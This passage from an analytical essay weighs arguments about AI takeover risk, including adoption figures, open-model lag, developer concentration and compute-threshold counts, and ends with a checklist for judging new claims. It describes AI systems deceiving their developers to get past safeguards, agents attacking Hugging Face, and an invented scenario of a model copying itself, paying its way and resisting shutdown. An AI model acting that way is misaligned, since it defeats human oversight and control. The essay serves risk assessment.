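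The figures are open to dispute. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults used generative AI. People often compare this with the 20% who had adopted personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores the high price of computers and how many hours people use each technology. Accounting for these differences, they argue, AI may have spread more slowly than computers did. They also point to Threads, a social media app that at first grew as fast as ChatGPT but had little lasting success.

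New AI features reach everyone at once, so people have to decide immediately whether to use each one, even if most decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why AI seems to be spreading faster than it is. A worried observer could take the pressure to adopt these features as evidence that people are using them.

Even if the fast figures are right, the share of lawyers using AI can't quadruple again, because it would pass 100%. If takeover risk followed adoption, it would have to level off at about the time every lawyer used AI, which is implausible. After that, any growth in risk would come from greater capability or deeper use, which a count of users doesn't measure.

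Widespread use of AI could contribute to takeover in two ways. Heavy use pays for computing power, which makes better systems, and people who use AI may later hand decisions over to it. Neither effect is proportional to use. In the invented formula from earlier, a system needs a capability of 100 − 80s to be dangerous, where s is the share of a society's critical functions that people have handed to AI. If s doubles from 1% to 2%, the required capability falls from 99.2 to 98.4. If s doubles from 30% to 60%, it falls from 76 to 52. A system with a capability of 70 would therefore become dangerous during the second doubling but not the first.

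Growth in the number of users is poor evidence about takeover but good evidence about ordinary errors, such as wrongly rejected benefit claims. Data on how much critical institutions have handed over to AI would be better evidence about takeover.

### "Open models trail by months, so no laboratory can pull far ahead"

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a broader version of this argument in an August 2025 post. *David Sacks is correct* (2025), on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, reproduces the post in full. Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He said that the leading models instead had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible if one of them had taken off. He counted five major American companies competing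 at the frontier and expected open-source models to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.

He also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI instead of one dominant system. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took the main message to be that fear of a single dominant model now looked far-fetched. Sacks was more cautious, writing that the race was highly dynamic and that this could change.

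Sacks was right that a company which had already taken off would not keep losing its lead. The repeated changes of lead were decent evidence that no take-off was publicly under way in the summer of 2025. But *AI 2027* puts take-off in 2027, after AI systems start to automate research, so they are only weak evidence against that scenario.

Suppose two laboratories each improve by one point a month, and the follower is four months behind. At 100 points, a system can do most AI research, and progress speeds up to four points a month. The leader reaches 100 when the follower is at 96. Four months later, the follower reaches 100 and the leader is at 116. The lag is still four months, but the gap has grown from 4 points to 16. Until the leader reached 100, even perfect data on the lag would have been the same whether or not the speed-up was coming.

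The observer wouldn't have perfect data either, since comparisons of released models leave out internal ones.

Cowen added that he was pleased with GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, but that it didn't support the more extreme scenarios, "quite the contrary". Many readers moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this strange. Its thesis is that effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, so it is neither supported by a disappointing model nor refuted by a breakthrough. The guide also questions how reliable people's evidence was if one product update changed their view of the whole future.

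A laboratory's lead over its rivals may not matter at all for misalignment. A system can deceive its developer if it is capable enough to get past that developer's safeguards, and a rival's equally good system doesn't improve those safeguards. Five laboratories could each run the misalignment cycle at once without any of them pulling ahead. A narrow lead may even add to the danger, because it gives each laboratory a reason to skip tests.

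The argument is stronger for the harm Sacks fears most, one company joining with the state to censor and control people, because several strong rivals make that harder. A short lag also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that restricting a dangerous model gains only a few months. Evidence on whether a laboratory could pull far ahead would have to come from inside the companies: when staff began using each system, how much faster those systems make research, and whether a rival's progress speeds up soon afterwards.

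### "Only a few companies can train frontier systems, so the danger is contained"

Supporters of nonproliferation, who want to keep the most dangerous AI in few hands, come closest to making this argument. They need to believe only that having it in many hands would be worse, not that the few hands are safe. Thompson, for example, argues that AI may be dangerous enough for the government to stop companies from selling some products.

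Narayanan and Kapoor object that a nonproliferation policy relies on a single chokepoint. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they warn that one technical breakthrough that made training cheaper could break it, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences in the meantime. In their original essay, they accept that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, but say it would make other risks worse by concentrating the market. Sacks also wants to avoid a field with few strong companies, but for political reasons.

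"Contained" can mean that the danger is easy to watch or that it can't get out. The number of developers mostly affects the first. Three laboratories are easier to inspect than thirty, and they can agree on a pause more easily. With fewer developers, a careless one is also less likely. In the earlier example, where each developer had an independent 2% chance of a serious failure, cutting the number from thirty to three lowers the chance of at least one failure from 45.5% to 5.9%.

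Having few frontier developers does not by itself contain the danger. Only a handful of companies had frontier systems in July 2026, and one company's agents still attacked Hugging Face. Someone who steals a model's parameters doesn't need the chips that trained it, and other developers publish open-weight models with similar capabilities some months later. The few companies able to train the best systems may also have enormous numbers of customers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data on a catastrophic scale. Having only one developer would make that accident worse.

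So the argument partly holds for races between developers and for reckless releases, but fails for the misalignment cycle and for theft. The relevant evidence on whether the danger is contained is how well the companies protect their models' parameters, what their agents can reach on the internet, and how soon followers match the abilities in question.

### "The number of models above a compute threshold is rising, so the frontier is spreading"

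Under the words "Rising Competition", a 2025 report by the investment firm BOND showed a 1,150% increase over two years in releases of large models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. It counted a model as large if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. That is 12.5 times as many releases, but the chart's scale stops at 25 a year, so the starting number was at most about two.

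BOND's threshold of 10^23 FLOP was far below the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times BOND's threshold. Counting models above 10^23 FLOP therefore doesn't show how many developers are competing at the frontier. The count may well be rising, and that may be good news, but the frontier could still be moving further ahead of most of those models.

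In Epoch's median scenario, as in the forecast described earlier, the number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows much faster than the number close to the largest training run. About 30 models pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The number released each year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by only 11% a year, to 11 in 2030.

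In its pessimistic scenario, disappointing progress stops investment from growing, and only one or two developers can keep paying for the largest runs, so only three models a year come close to them. The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61 by 2030. In its most optimistic scenario, that number reaches 528, and more than 50 models a year are near the frontier. The number of models above the threshold therefore rises steeply whether the frontier spreads or is almost a monopoly.

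The total also depends on which models are counted. Epoch counts a model only if it involved a new training run, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one. A list that included every retrained version would grow faster. Epoch also leaves out unannounced models, such as those a laboratory keeps for internal use.

Epoch uses a count of models above a training-compute threshold to warn that a rule such as the EU's will soon cover a great many models unless regulators raise the threshold. The count also suits scenarios in which the danger starts at a fixed level of skill, though only roughly, because more efficient training lets models reach that level with less compute over time.

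A better way to find out whether the frontier is spreading would be to repeat, every year, the earlier count of developers within four months of the leader. A reader who fears a race and an investor who hopes for competition would both need that number.

### Five questions for a new claim

New versions of these arguments appear whenever someone publishes a new figure. An invented example is "Downloads of open-weight models doubled this year, so the risk of AI escaping human control has doubled."

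1. **What exactly does the figure count?** It counts downloads. That is neither developers nor users, since one engineer may download the same model every time she sets up a machine, and most people who use AI never download a model.
2. **What are the steps of the scenario, and what does each one need?** Suppose the scenario is a model that copies itself and pays its own way. It needs a copy that nobody controls, the skill to earn or steal money, and the ability to avoid being shut down. One copy could be enough to start it.
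3. **What joins the figure to those needs, and how long does it take?** More downloads could mean more people who might set a copy loose. But if no downloadable model is skilled enough to pay its own way, doubling the copies leaves the risk where it was. If one is skilled enough, the first few thousand copies may have mattered more than the next million.
4. **Would the figure look different if the conclusion were false?** Probably not. Downloads would also double if companies were installing harmless translation software.
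5. **What would show the danger more directly, and who could find out?** A testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could measure whether the strongest open-weight models can cover their running costs in a closed environment, and whether they resist when someone tries to switch them off.
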